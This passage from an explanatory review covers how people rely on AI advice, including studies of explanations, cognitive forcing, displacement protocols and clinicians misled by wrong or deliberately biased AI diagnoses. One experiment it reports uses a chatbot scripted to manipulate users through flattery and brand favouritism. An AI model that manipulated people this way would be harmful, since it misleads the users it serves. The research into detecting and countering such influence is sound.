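| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per maze, hard maze | About 2.5 times lower |

The written directions gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), and people who got them followed wrong recommendations about as often as people who got no explanation. In the last study, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

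A small calculation shows how these results fit together. Let V be the value of a right answer to the person, S the effort of solving the maze, and K the effort of checking the explanation, all in cents. Let r be how reliable the person thinks the AI is. Suppose that checking always reveals a mistake, and that someone who finds one then solves the maze. Compared with accepting the recommendation unchecked, the expected gain from checking is

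(1 − r)(V − S) − K.

Without an explanation, a person can check the recommendation only by solving the maze, and the expected gain from checking is (1 − r)V − S. A person who cares only about this gain checks when it is above zero. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | r | V | S | K | Expected gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, no explanation | 80% | 50 | 2 | – | +8 | Solve |
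| Easy maze, highlighted path | 80% | 50 | 2 | 1 | +8.6 | Check |
| Hard maze, no explanation | 80% | 50 | 15 | – | −5 | Accept |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 80% | 50 | 15 | 2 | +5 | Check |
| Hard maze, written directions | 80% | 50 | 15 | 10 | −3 | Accept |
| Hard maze, highlighted path, lower reward | 80% | 20 | 15 | 2 | −1 | Accept |
| Hard maze, highlighted path, AI seems more reliable | 95% | 50 | 15 | 2 | −0.25 | Accept |

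The explanation makes no difference in the easy maze, because people would notice a wrong recommendation without it. In the hard maze, it leads people to check a recommendation they would otherwise have accepted.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain the results of Bansal and colleagues. Judging a review may be so easy that an explanation saves no effort, while checking an argument about a law-school question may be almost as hard as answering it. This is plausible, but they did not measure either kind of effort for those tasks. If researchers estimate effort only after seeing the results, they can fit the account to almost any outcome.

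The account also doesn't explain why, on beer reviews and law-school questions, explanations made people do worse when the AI was wrong. If explanations only changed the effort of checking, people could ignore a useless one and do no worse than without it. A possible reason, given in the last row of the table, is that an explanation can make the AI seem more reliable. Someone who thinks the AI is right 95% of the time has less reason to check than someone who thinks it is right 80% of the time. The maze studies were unlikely to show this effect because the researchers tried to keep trust from affecting the results, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and not telling participants how accurate it was.

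The maze explanations also made mistakes unusually easy to see, because a path through a wall is plainly wrong. Highlighted words in a review can look reasonable even when the conclusion is wrong. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong recommendation. But software that can detect an illegal move could withdraw the recommendation instead.

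### Transparency in human-factors experiments

Human-factors researchers study the same problem as "transparency", which means giving operators information that helps them understand what the automation is doing. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that transparency had a large positive effect on the accuracy of people working with automation. Transparency also made them depend on the automation more, which helps only if the advice is usually right or people can tell when it isn't.

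Newer results are less consistent. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students steer a simulated ship away from another vessel with an aid that recommended which way to turn. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took the rules of navigation into account. Its recommendations were right 87.5% of the time. The students followed 72% of the correct recommendations and 68% of the wrong ones. In an earlier study, in which the aid ignored those rules, the figures were 66% and 85%.

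Designers of explanations hope for those changes, but the evidence is weak. The researchers compared two separate studies instead of assigning students to groups at random. They had also changed how the aid worked, which may have made its mistakes easier to spot. The paper also reports some of the earlier figures inconsistently.

The second experiment did have a control group. Half of the 56 students in the experiment saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. The aid was right on 75% of turns.

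| | Followed correct turn advice | Followed wrong turn advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence shown | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| No confidence shown | 74.5% | 51.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The confidence figures may have been too vague to help. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid was right about 59% of the time on difficult turns and every time on easy ones.

Students followed the aid less on difficult turns (64%) than on easy ones (81%), the opposite of what happened in the maze studies. This is probably because the students received a score after every turn and could learn from it that the aid made more mistakes on difficult turns. In the main part of the maze studies, participants got no feedback, and the AI was no less accurate on harder mazes.

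It is also unclear whether following the wrong advice did any harm. When the advice was wrong, students who followed it passed the other ship at a greater distance, on average, than students who overruled it. The researchers defined the correct turn by a combination of safety, efficiency and navigation rules, so how often students followed wrong advice is a poor measure of the harm caused by the aid's errors here.

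### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such explanations on 308 American adults in August 2024. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. In a pilot test, people had got each question right less than half the time. The researchers had ChatGPT argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. Participants saw the wrong answer half the time. Answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

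| What came with the answer | Participants right when the model was right | Participants right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Compared with a bare answer, an explanation raised accuracy by 11 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. By the break-even calculation from the first section, explanations therefore improved average accuracy as long as the model was right more than about 29% of the time. Compared with sources alone, an explanation alone gave better average accuracy only if the model was right more than about 75% of the time.

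The participants' other answers suggest that the explanations made checking seem less necessary. When the model was wrong and gave no sources, adding an explanation raised people's average confidence in their own answer from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The share who would have asked a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%.

Some explanations did expose the mistake. The one about Brazil gave the answer "yes" but included population figures that implied about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. Participants who saw them were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for those who saw consistent explanations for wrong answers. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier.

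When the model was wrong, participants who opened at least one source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Sources helped, but most people who opened one still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were mostly accurate. People in the life-support experiment similarly followed a wrong diagnosis after opening every reading they needed. Opening a source doesn't mean reading it carefully, and the people who opened sources may have differed from the rest. Still, the calculation above was too optimistic in assuming that checking always reveals a mistake. If checking did so only a quarter of the time, it would no longer be worth the effort for the highlighted path in the hard maze.

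Longer explanations take even more effort to check. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), users described language models' step-by-step reasoning as too long, repetitive and hard to follow. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong gave 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. People preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms. Designers who choose the formats users like could therefore make mistakes harder to find.

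People may also judge a model's reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), another experiment with planted errors, people who agreed more with the model's answer noticed fewer errors in its reasoning. This is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since noticing an error is a good reason to disagree.

### When an explanation lowers the failure cost

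Two 2026 experiments had quite different results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice that combined several kinds of data, with and without written explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* used law-school admission questions and an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| Experiment | Followed correct advice, without and with explanation | Corrected wrong advice, without and with explanation |
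|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% (not significant) |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

In the first, explanations barely changed how much wrong recommendations hurt people's performance. In the second, they reduced the harm considerably, although people still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. One reason may be that readers can spot faulty reasoning in law-school questions without outside knowledge. That can't fully explain the result, because Bansal and colleagues used similar questions and found the opposite. However, a person wrote their arguments for wrong answers and tried to make them sound as good as the arguments for right ones.

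In the email-sorting experiment by Bogani and colleagues, people did better on wrong labels when they saw the features behind them. This also fits the idea that explanations lower the failure cost when the reasons reveal the mistake. Explanations tend to leave the failure cost unchanged or raise it when the reasons for a wrong answer look as good as those for a right one. Persuasive wording doesn't help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, with no meaningful gain in accuracy.

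The wider literature is just as mixed. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention, such as adding an explanation, improved appropriate reliance. Five reported that it made reliance worse, and six found no explicit effect.

People may not read even a good explanation if the AI is rarely wrong, because checking then seems less worthwhile, as in Dell'Acqua's model. Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile. If people believed the AI was right 98% of the time, checking the highlighted path in the hard maze would be worthwhile for a right answer worth 500 cents, but not for one worth 50. Explanations may therefore work better for a doctor who worries about each patient than for a volunteer paid a few cents per answer, if the doctor has time to read them.

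## Does it help to decide before seeing the AI's answer?

Deciding first can make people follow wrong advice less often, but it doesn't reliably improve their decisions overall. In two studies that tested both orders, clinicians were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer straight away.

An explanation helps only people who read it, and many don't, for the reasons given in the previous section. Cognitive forcing is meant to solve this by adding a step that makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer. In the best-known version, the AI-after-human protocol, people give their own answer before they see the AI's.

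### How forcing changes the person's part

Having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation is meant to restore the forward reasoning that, according to Zhang and colleagues, a recommendation cuts short. They have to work from the case itself, and the recommendation then confirms or contradicts their answer. The advice and the degree of automation stay the same, so if answering first reduces the loss in performance when the AI fails, designers can keep the recommendation.

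Doctors used forcing steps before they had AI, such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a rule that they must explicitly exclude an alternative diagnosis. Designers of AI aids have several other options besides asking for a first answer:

- **A wait:** the AI's answer appears only after a delay.
- **Advice on request:** the answer stays hidden until the person asks for it.
- **A partial explanation:** the person sees the answer with some of the reasoning missing and has to work out the rest.
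- **A question:** the software asks why the AI might be wrong or, in a writing task, asks about the AI's plan before showing its draft.

These steps don't all force the same amount of thought. People can let their minds wander during a delay, and someone who never asks for advice avoids the AI's mistakes by working without it.

### Replacing an ingredient

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely evaluate each recommendation and explanation, and instead decide whether to follow the AI from a general impression of how good it is. The researchers tested three forcing steps on 199 online participants in the United States. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options.

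A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time; otherwise, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation, and some of them also saw its confidence. In the forcing groups, participants saw the suggestion only after answering the question themselves, after waiting 30 seconds, or if they clicked a button. Each participant answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, usually with a different kind of help in each.

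| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people using it chose the right ingredient less often than people with no AI. Forcing roughly halved that gap, from 41 percentage points to 22. It did not significantly change average accuracy on either measure.

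The results pool all three forcing steps, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is better evidence for forcing steps in general than for deciding first.

Forcing steps reduced errors on wrong advice but left the average about the same, so people seem to have done worse when the advice was right. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so the averages imply that people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw correct advice at once, and about 67% of the time with a forcing step. By the break-even calculation from the first section, forcing improves the average only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. If a mistake made on wrong advice does five times as much harm as one made on right advice, that limit rises to about 95%. These figures are rough because the five-point loss could be due to chance.

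Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, but the average ratings show little of it. Although people found the forcing designs more complex, their willingness to use the system often did not differ significantly (3.62 on a five-point scale with forcing and 3.78 without). The trade-off appears mainly in correlations. People who liked and trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong, but they may have liked it less because they noticed its mistakes.

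The researchers conclude that forcing helped people high in need for cognition more than people low in it. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. Only the first gain is significant, which is weaker evidence for their conclusion than a direct test showing that the two gains differ. When only the choice of ingredient is counted, both groups gained significantly and by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group).

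### Clinicians who decide first

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, compared ways of combining clinicians with AI in four diagnostic studies:

- 14 radiologists judged whether 240 knee MRI scans were normal. They saw the AI's answer at once for half of the scans and decided first for the other half.
- 44 medical professionals classified 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs). The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's answer at once or decide first.
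- 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays, always deciding first.
- 256 specialists and trainees assessed up to 90 short endoscopy videos, always deciding first.

| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Clinician sees the AI's answer at once | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Clinician decides first, then sees it | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
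| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Seeing the AI's answer at once beat deciding first by 7 percentage points for MRI scans and by 16 for ECGs. Radiologists who decided first were barely more accurate after seeing the AI's answer than before. The orthopaedists also decided first, but they improved by 9 points after seeing the AI's answer, so deciding first doesn't always stop people from using good advice. No group of orthopaedists saw the AI's answer at once, however, so we can't tell which order would have been better for them.

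The ECG result needs some caution because the two groups may have differed in skill. Random assignment of 44 people can easily leave one group stronger. To reach 82% accuracy with an AI that was right 70% of the time, clinicians must have corrected at least 40% of its errors, even if they changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. That is a high rate, given that clinicians in the other group got only 54% right on their own. In the MRI study, the same radiologists used both orders, but on different scans.

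The study also reports only average accuracy, so deciding first may have protected clinicians from the AI's mistakes even though it lowered the average.

### Displacement

Under the displacement protocol, no clinician sees the AI's answer. One clinician reads the case, and software compares that reading with the AI's. If they agree, the case is closed. If they disagree, a second clinician reads the case without knowing about the disagreement, and the second reading is final. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, the result is a majority vote among the two clinicians and the AI.

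Let h be the accuracy of a clinician and a the accuracy of the AI. If all the judgements are independent,

accuracy = ha + (1 − h)ah + h(1 − a)h.

The first term covers cases where the first clinician and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the AI is right and the second clinician agrees with it. The third covers cases where only the first clinician is right and the second clinician agrees with them. For the MRI study, h is 0.76 and a is 0.80, so the terms are about 0.61, 0.15 and 0.12. Their sum before rounding is about 87%, which matches the result in the table.

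Hiding the AI's answer does not prevent the AI's errors from lowering accuracy. By the same formula, displacement is right 94% of the time when the AI is right and 58% of the time when it is wrong. A clinician alone is right 76% of the time, so accuracy rises by 18 points when the AI is right and falls by 18 when it is wrong. It falls because a wrong AI answer sends correct first readings to a second clinician, who overturns some of them.

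The formula also explains why displacement did badly with ECGs. A clinician who is right 54% of the time settles disagreements little better than a coin toss. Displacement beats the AI alone only if

a < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²).

For the radiologists, that means an AI less than 91% accurate. For the ECG readers, it means one below 58%, but their AI was right 70% of the time. As models improve, displacement will make sense on accuracy alone for fewer groups of clinicians.

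Much of the benefit comes from adding another opinion. If a third radiologist of average skill replaced the AI in the vote, the MRI figure would be about 85%, again assuming independent judgements. A fair comparison would therefore include clinicians voting without AI. Displacement also takes more work than showing one clinician the AI's answer. In the MRI study, the AI and the first reader disagreed on 32% of cases, so 100 scans would need 132 readings.

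Cabitza and colleagues simulated this protocol by randomly combining first answers that clinicians had recorded in the studies, so no clinicians worked under it. Their margin of error for displacement shrinks the more often the computer repeats the simulation, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with different clinicians. The claim that displacement was significantly better for MRI scans than seeing the AI's answer immediately (87% against 84%) is therefore doubtful.

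### Where forcing failed

Newer experiments give mixed results for other kinds of forcing. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, summarise an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into participants' decisions, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

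Judging violence is harder than finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, which was visible in the photograph. Deciding first can protect people from the AI's mistakes only if their own answers tend to be right when the AI is wrong. In the ingredient experiment, unaided people were right on about half of the questions that the AI got wrong. If people judging violence share the AI's bias, their first answer will reflect it, and the AI's recommendation will seem to confirm that answer.

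In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone got a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but less than showing the complete solution did. This fits the maze results in the previous section, where a complete path made mistakes easy to see. Leaving out part of the path makes people think more, but it also removes evidence they could use to find the error.

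In an experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Separate software warned some participants, either before the conversation or whenever it detected manipulation. Some versions of the warning also required participants to respond.

| Warning | Steered recommendations followed |
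|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| During the conversation | 53.7% |
| During the conversation, with a required written response | 63.0% |

Only the warning that did not require a written response significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that requiring a response did harm, only that more effort does not automatically give more protection. With about 30 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from requiring a response. The experiment also did not test deciding before seeing the AI's answer, since participants saw the chatbot's suggestions as they worked.

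Forcing may increase some errors. De Brito Duarte and Campos, in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, argue that it could reduce some biases while making others worse. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can make people more likely to follow automation when they shouldn't.

### Commitment or better judgement

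People who decide before seeing the AI's answer may reject wrong advice because they have already thought about the case and so weigh the evidence better, or because they stick to the answer they committed to. Both reduce overreliance, but commitment also makes people reject good advice.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 30 cases. The AI is right on 20 of them and the person on 10. The numbers in this example are invented.

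| | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the AI's answer at once | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 30 |
| Decides first and is more committed | 10 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 15 of 30 |
| Decides first and weighs the evidence better | 16 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 23 of 30 |

If an experiment measured only overreliance, both kinds of deciding first, commitment and better weighing, would look like successes, even though commitment made the final answers worse. In Guo and colleagues' terms, commitment lowers reliance in all cases, while better weighing reduces the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases.

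Commitment to their own answer may explain why, in the MRI study, radiologists who decided first gained only one point from an AI that was more accurate than they were. Professionals may be especially prone to this. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* found that mental-health practitioners mostly favoured AI suggestions that matched what they already believed, and that those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them.

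The ingredient experiment points the other way. Suppose that forcing had simply made people ignore the AI on a random share of questions and otherwise treat it as people did who saw it at once. To be right 27% of the time when the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it on about 46% of questions:

0.46 × 49% + 0.54 × 8% ≈ 27%.

Their accuracy over all questions would then have been

0.46 × 42% + 0.54 × 56% ≈ 50%.

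It was actually 57%, so people seem to have been selective about when to use the AI. That doesn't prove they examined its explanations more carefully. They may have kept the answers they felt sure of and taken the AI's suggestion for the rest, or asked for advice only when they had no idea.

Experimenters could separate the two effects more directly by asking some participants to revise a stranger's first answer instead of their own. These participants would have the same information as people who decided first, but no answer of their own to defend. If they accepted more good advice than people who decided first, but no more bad advice, commitment would be harmful. Experimenters could also compare recording an answer with waiting for the same length of time, since both give people time to think but only recording an answer makes them commit.

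To compare either group with people who see the AI's answer at once, researchers also need to know what those people would have decided alone. They can ask participants to judge the same cases without AI several weeks earlier, then count how often each group follows the AI when its answer differs from their earlier judgement. The time people spend on the explanation after a disagreement would show whether they looked at the evidence again, although the life-support experiment showed that people can look at evidence without noticing what is wrong.

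### The price in time

Under the AI-after-human protocol, a person decides every case and then reconsiders it, which Cabitza and colleagues count as two decisions. A 30-second wait per case adds 50 minutes over 100 cases. People gain little from this extra time if the AI is nearly always right. Deciding first also didn't help people learn in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, so designers can't assume that the extra effort will build skill.

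Order still matters in some tasks. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves. They suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the final decision, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the person's motivation to think. This would save time and preserve more of the benefit of good advice. But if the software chose those cases mainly by the AI's confidence, people would see the AI's most confident mistakes with no forcing step.

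## How does wrong AI advice affect medical diagnosis?

Wrong AI advice can make clinicians less accurate than they are with no AI. In an experiment with 457 clinicians, a biased AI lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, while a normal one raised it by about 3. There is much less evidence on whether the loss grows as the AI does more of the diagnosis, because researchers have seldom given doctors the same wrong advice in more than one form.

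### Wrong categories for mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The suggestion was right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Expected over the 40 images |
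|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column gives expected accuracy, calculated with the first section's formula at a reliability of 70%. Only the very experienced group did better than the 70% a radiologist would have scored by copying every suggestion.

These figures compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones. People often quote them as the damage done by wrong advice, but measuring that damage requires a comparison with no advice, because right suggestions may have raised accuracy. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right with no suggestions. Then about 20 points of their 60-point gap would be a gain from right suggestions, and 40 points would be a loss from wrong ones.

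### Measuring the loss against unaided clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues did measure an unaided baseline, in a 2023 experiment that Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They worked in 13 US states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model also rated these diagnoses. Half of the clinicians were shown a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray the model used, in addition to its ratings.

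For three of the patients, the researchers used models deliberately trained to be biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Without a model, clinicians were correct about 73% of the time, and the table shows the change in their accuracy with the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
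| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps should have made some of the bias easy to spot, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. In the maze studies, people noticed when a highlighted path went through a wall. But to spot the bias in a heatmap that highlights bone, a clinician has to know that bone density is not evidence of pneumonia and suspect that the model might be using it. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, and that the heatmaps' small benefit with biased models was not statistically significant.

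MDedge reports that the biased models without heatmaps mostly lowered specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease in patients who did not have it.

These figures allow a break-even calculation. Let r be the share of patients for whom the model works normally, and assume that it is biased for the rest. Without heatmaps, the average change in accuracy is

2.9r − 11.3(1 − r),

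which is zero when r = 11.3/14.2, or about 80%. With heatmaps, the break-even point is 9.1/13.5, or about 67%, although part of that improvement may be due to chance. In this calculation, r is not the model's reliability, because the standard model was only reasonably accurate and its ordinary mistakes are already included in the 2.9 points.

If the model worked normally for 95% of patients but gave wrong advice for the other 5%, it would still raise average accuracy across all patients by about 2.2 points. If that 5% were the patients over 80, clinicians would diagnose them correctly only about 62% of the time, instead of 73% without the model. A hospital that looked only at its average accuracy would miss this drop.

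*Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment with written and visual explanations in a clinical setting, found that explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, a factually correct explanation misled people into agreeing with it. For example, a heatmap could mark a real shadow on the lung while the AI names the wrong cause. A doctor who confirms that the shadow is there may then accept the diagnosis too.

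### From similar images to a full list of diagnoses

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, varied the degree of automation in a study with photographs of skin lesions. The 302 participants judged the images with and without AI. Medical Xpress' *Study illustrates huge potential of human, artificial intelligence collaboration in medicine* (2020) describes the three forms of help:

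| What the AI showed | Degree of automation | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Similar images with known diagnoses | Information acquisition | No improvement |
| Probability that the lesion was malignant | Information analysis | No improvement |
| Probability of every possible diagnosis | Information analysis, nearly complete | 13% increase |

The most complete help was the most useful, as the lumberjack claim predicts for routine performance. A simpler explanation is that only the full list answered the question, since a high probability of malignancy doesn't identify which malignant disease the patient has. Participants could copy the diagnosis at the top of the list, so by the copying test it worked much like a recommendation.

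In another experiment, the researchers altered the AI's output to point to false diagnoses, and this misled participants at every level of expertise, including acknowledged experts. The result shows that an AI that names diagnoses can do harm, but not whether an AI that showed misleading similar images would have done less.

A later experiment with chest X-rays kept the degree of automation the same and varied the explanation. Between April and September 2022, 220 US physicians each diagnosed eight cases. For each case, they looked at the X-ray and then saw a diagnosis, supposedly from an AI, that they could accept, change or reject. The diagnosis was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

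| Explanation | Right with correct advice | Right with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the area | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The box clearly helped more when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the difference was not significant. A rough calculation from the number of readings shows that the box could then have made physicians anywhere from 11 points worse to 6 points better. Physicians who saw the box also agreed with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", which means relying on advice without verifying it.

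The harm probably depends at least as much on the particular mistake as on the explanation. About half of the physicians still gave the right diagnosis when the AI called a pneumonia in the upper right lung "pulmonary venous congestion", but only 8 of 58 did when it called a rib fracture a "pulmonary nodule". The fracture was hard to recognise even with correct advice, when only 54% of physicians got it right. The study had no unaided group, so it can't show how much of the error was due to the AI.

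### A wrong number and the treatment that follows

An AI that gives only a number can still change what doctors do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, residents (doctors in specialist training) saw risk estimates that did not match the images. The wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the residents' BI-RADS categories, but they did significantly worsen decisions about patient care. Even when residents assigned the right category, 19.4% of their decisions about care changed to follow the wrong estimate. Residents assigned the wrong category but made the right decision about care in only 4.3% of evaluations.

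These residents seem to have acted on the score even though it contradicted what they had seen, so a score can work as a default much as a recommendation does. The experiment did not test an explicit recommendation, which might have misled the residents more often. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that withholding a recommendation keeps a system from influencing the treatment decision.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists saw one of three forms of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Compared with a control group without advice, the single diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade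 report on the study, the step-by-step reasoning produced the best results.

The list has a lower level of automation than the single diagnosis and produced a slightly smaller gain, which is in the direction the lumberjack claim predicts. However, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely (−1.8 to 11.8 points for the single diagnosis and −4.0 to 9.0 for the list). The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice, so the averages include both right and wrong diagnoses and don't show which form did the most harm when GPT-4 was wrong.

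### Doctors who could ask a language model

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether doctors trained in using AI would catch a language model's mistakes. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. One group's advice contained no errors, while the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

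The training therefore did not make these doctors immune to flawed advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with. It also had no group working without GPT-4o, so like the mammogram experiment, it compares doctors given bad advice with doctors given good advice, not with doctors working unaided. Because consulting the model was optional, the result probably understates the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice.

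A model's ordinary mistakes are a better guide to practice than errors that researchers insert. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, giving 736 paired answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. When a physician's answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time.

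The model cited sources, and the physicians rated whether each source supported the answer. The ratings went along with large differences in how they treated its advice:

| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own right answer when the model was wrong | 92% | 35% |

A supporting source was associated with a 43-point gain when the model was right and a 57-point loss when it was wrong. Among disagreements where either the physician or the model was right, the gain outweighs the loss if the model is right more than 57% of the time. A good model probably exceeds that threshold, but physicians still abandon most of the right answers it contradicts.

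The sources may not have caused this. A physician who already believes the model's answer may be more inclined to say that a source supports it. In an experiment with the general public, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned whether people saw sources, and seeing them made people more accurate when the model was wrong. The two results are compatible if people use sources to catch the model's mistakes but are misled when a source appears to confirm one.

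Physicians were harder to mislead in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026). They rarely switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one when the AI erred, though they were more likely to do so when its output came early.

### Whether experience protects

Experience partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the clearest evidence because it includes unaided readings. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless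 structure as an aneurysm.

| Readers | Saw nothing suspicious, no AI | Saw nothing suspicious, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

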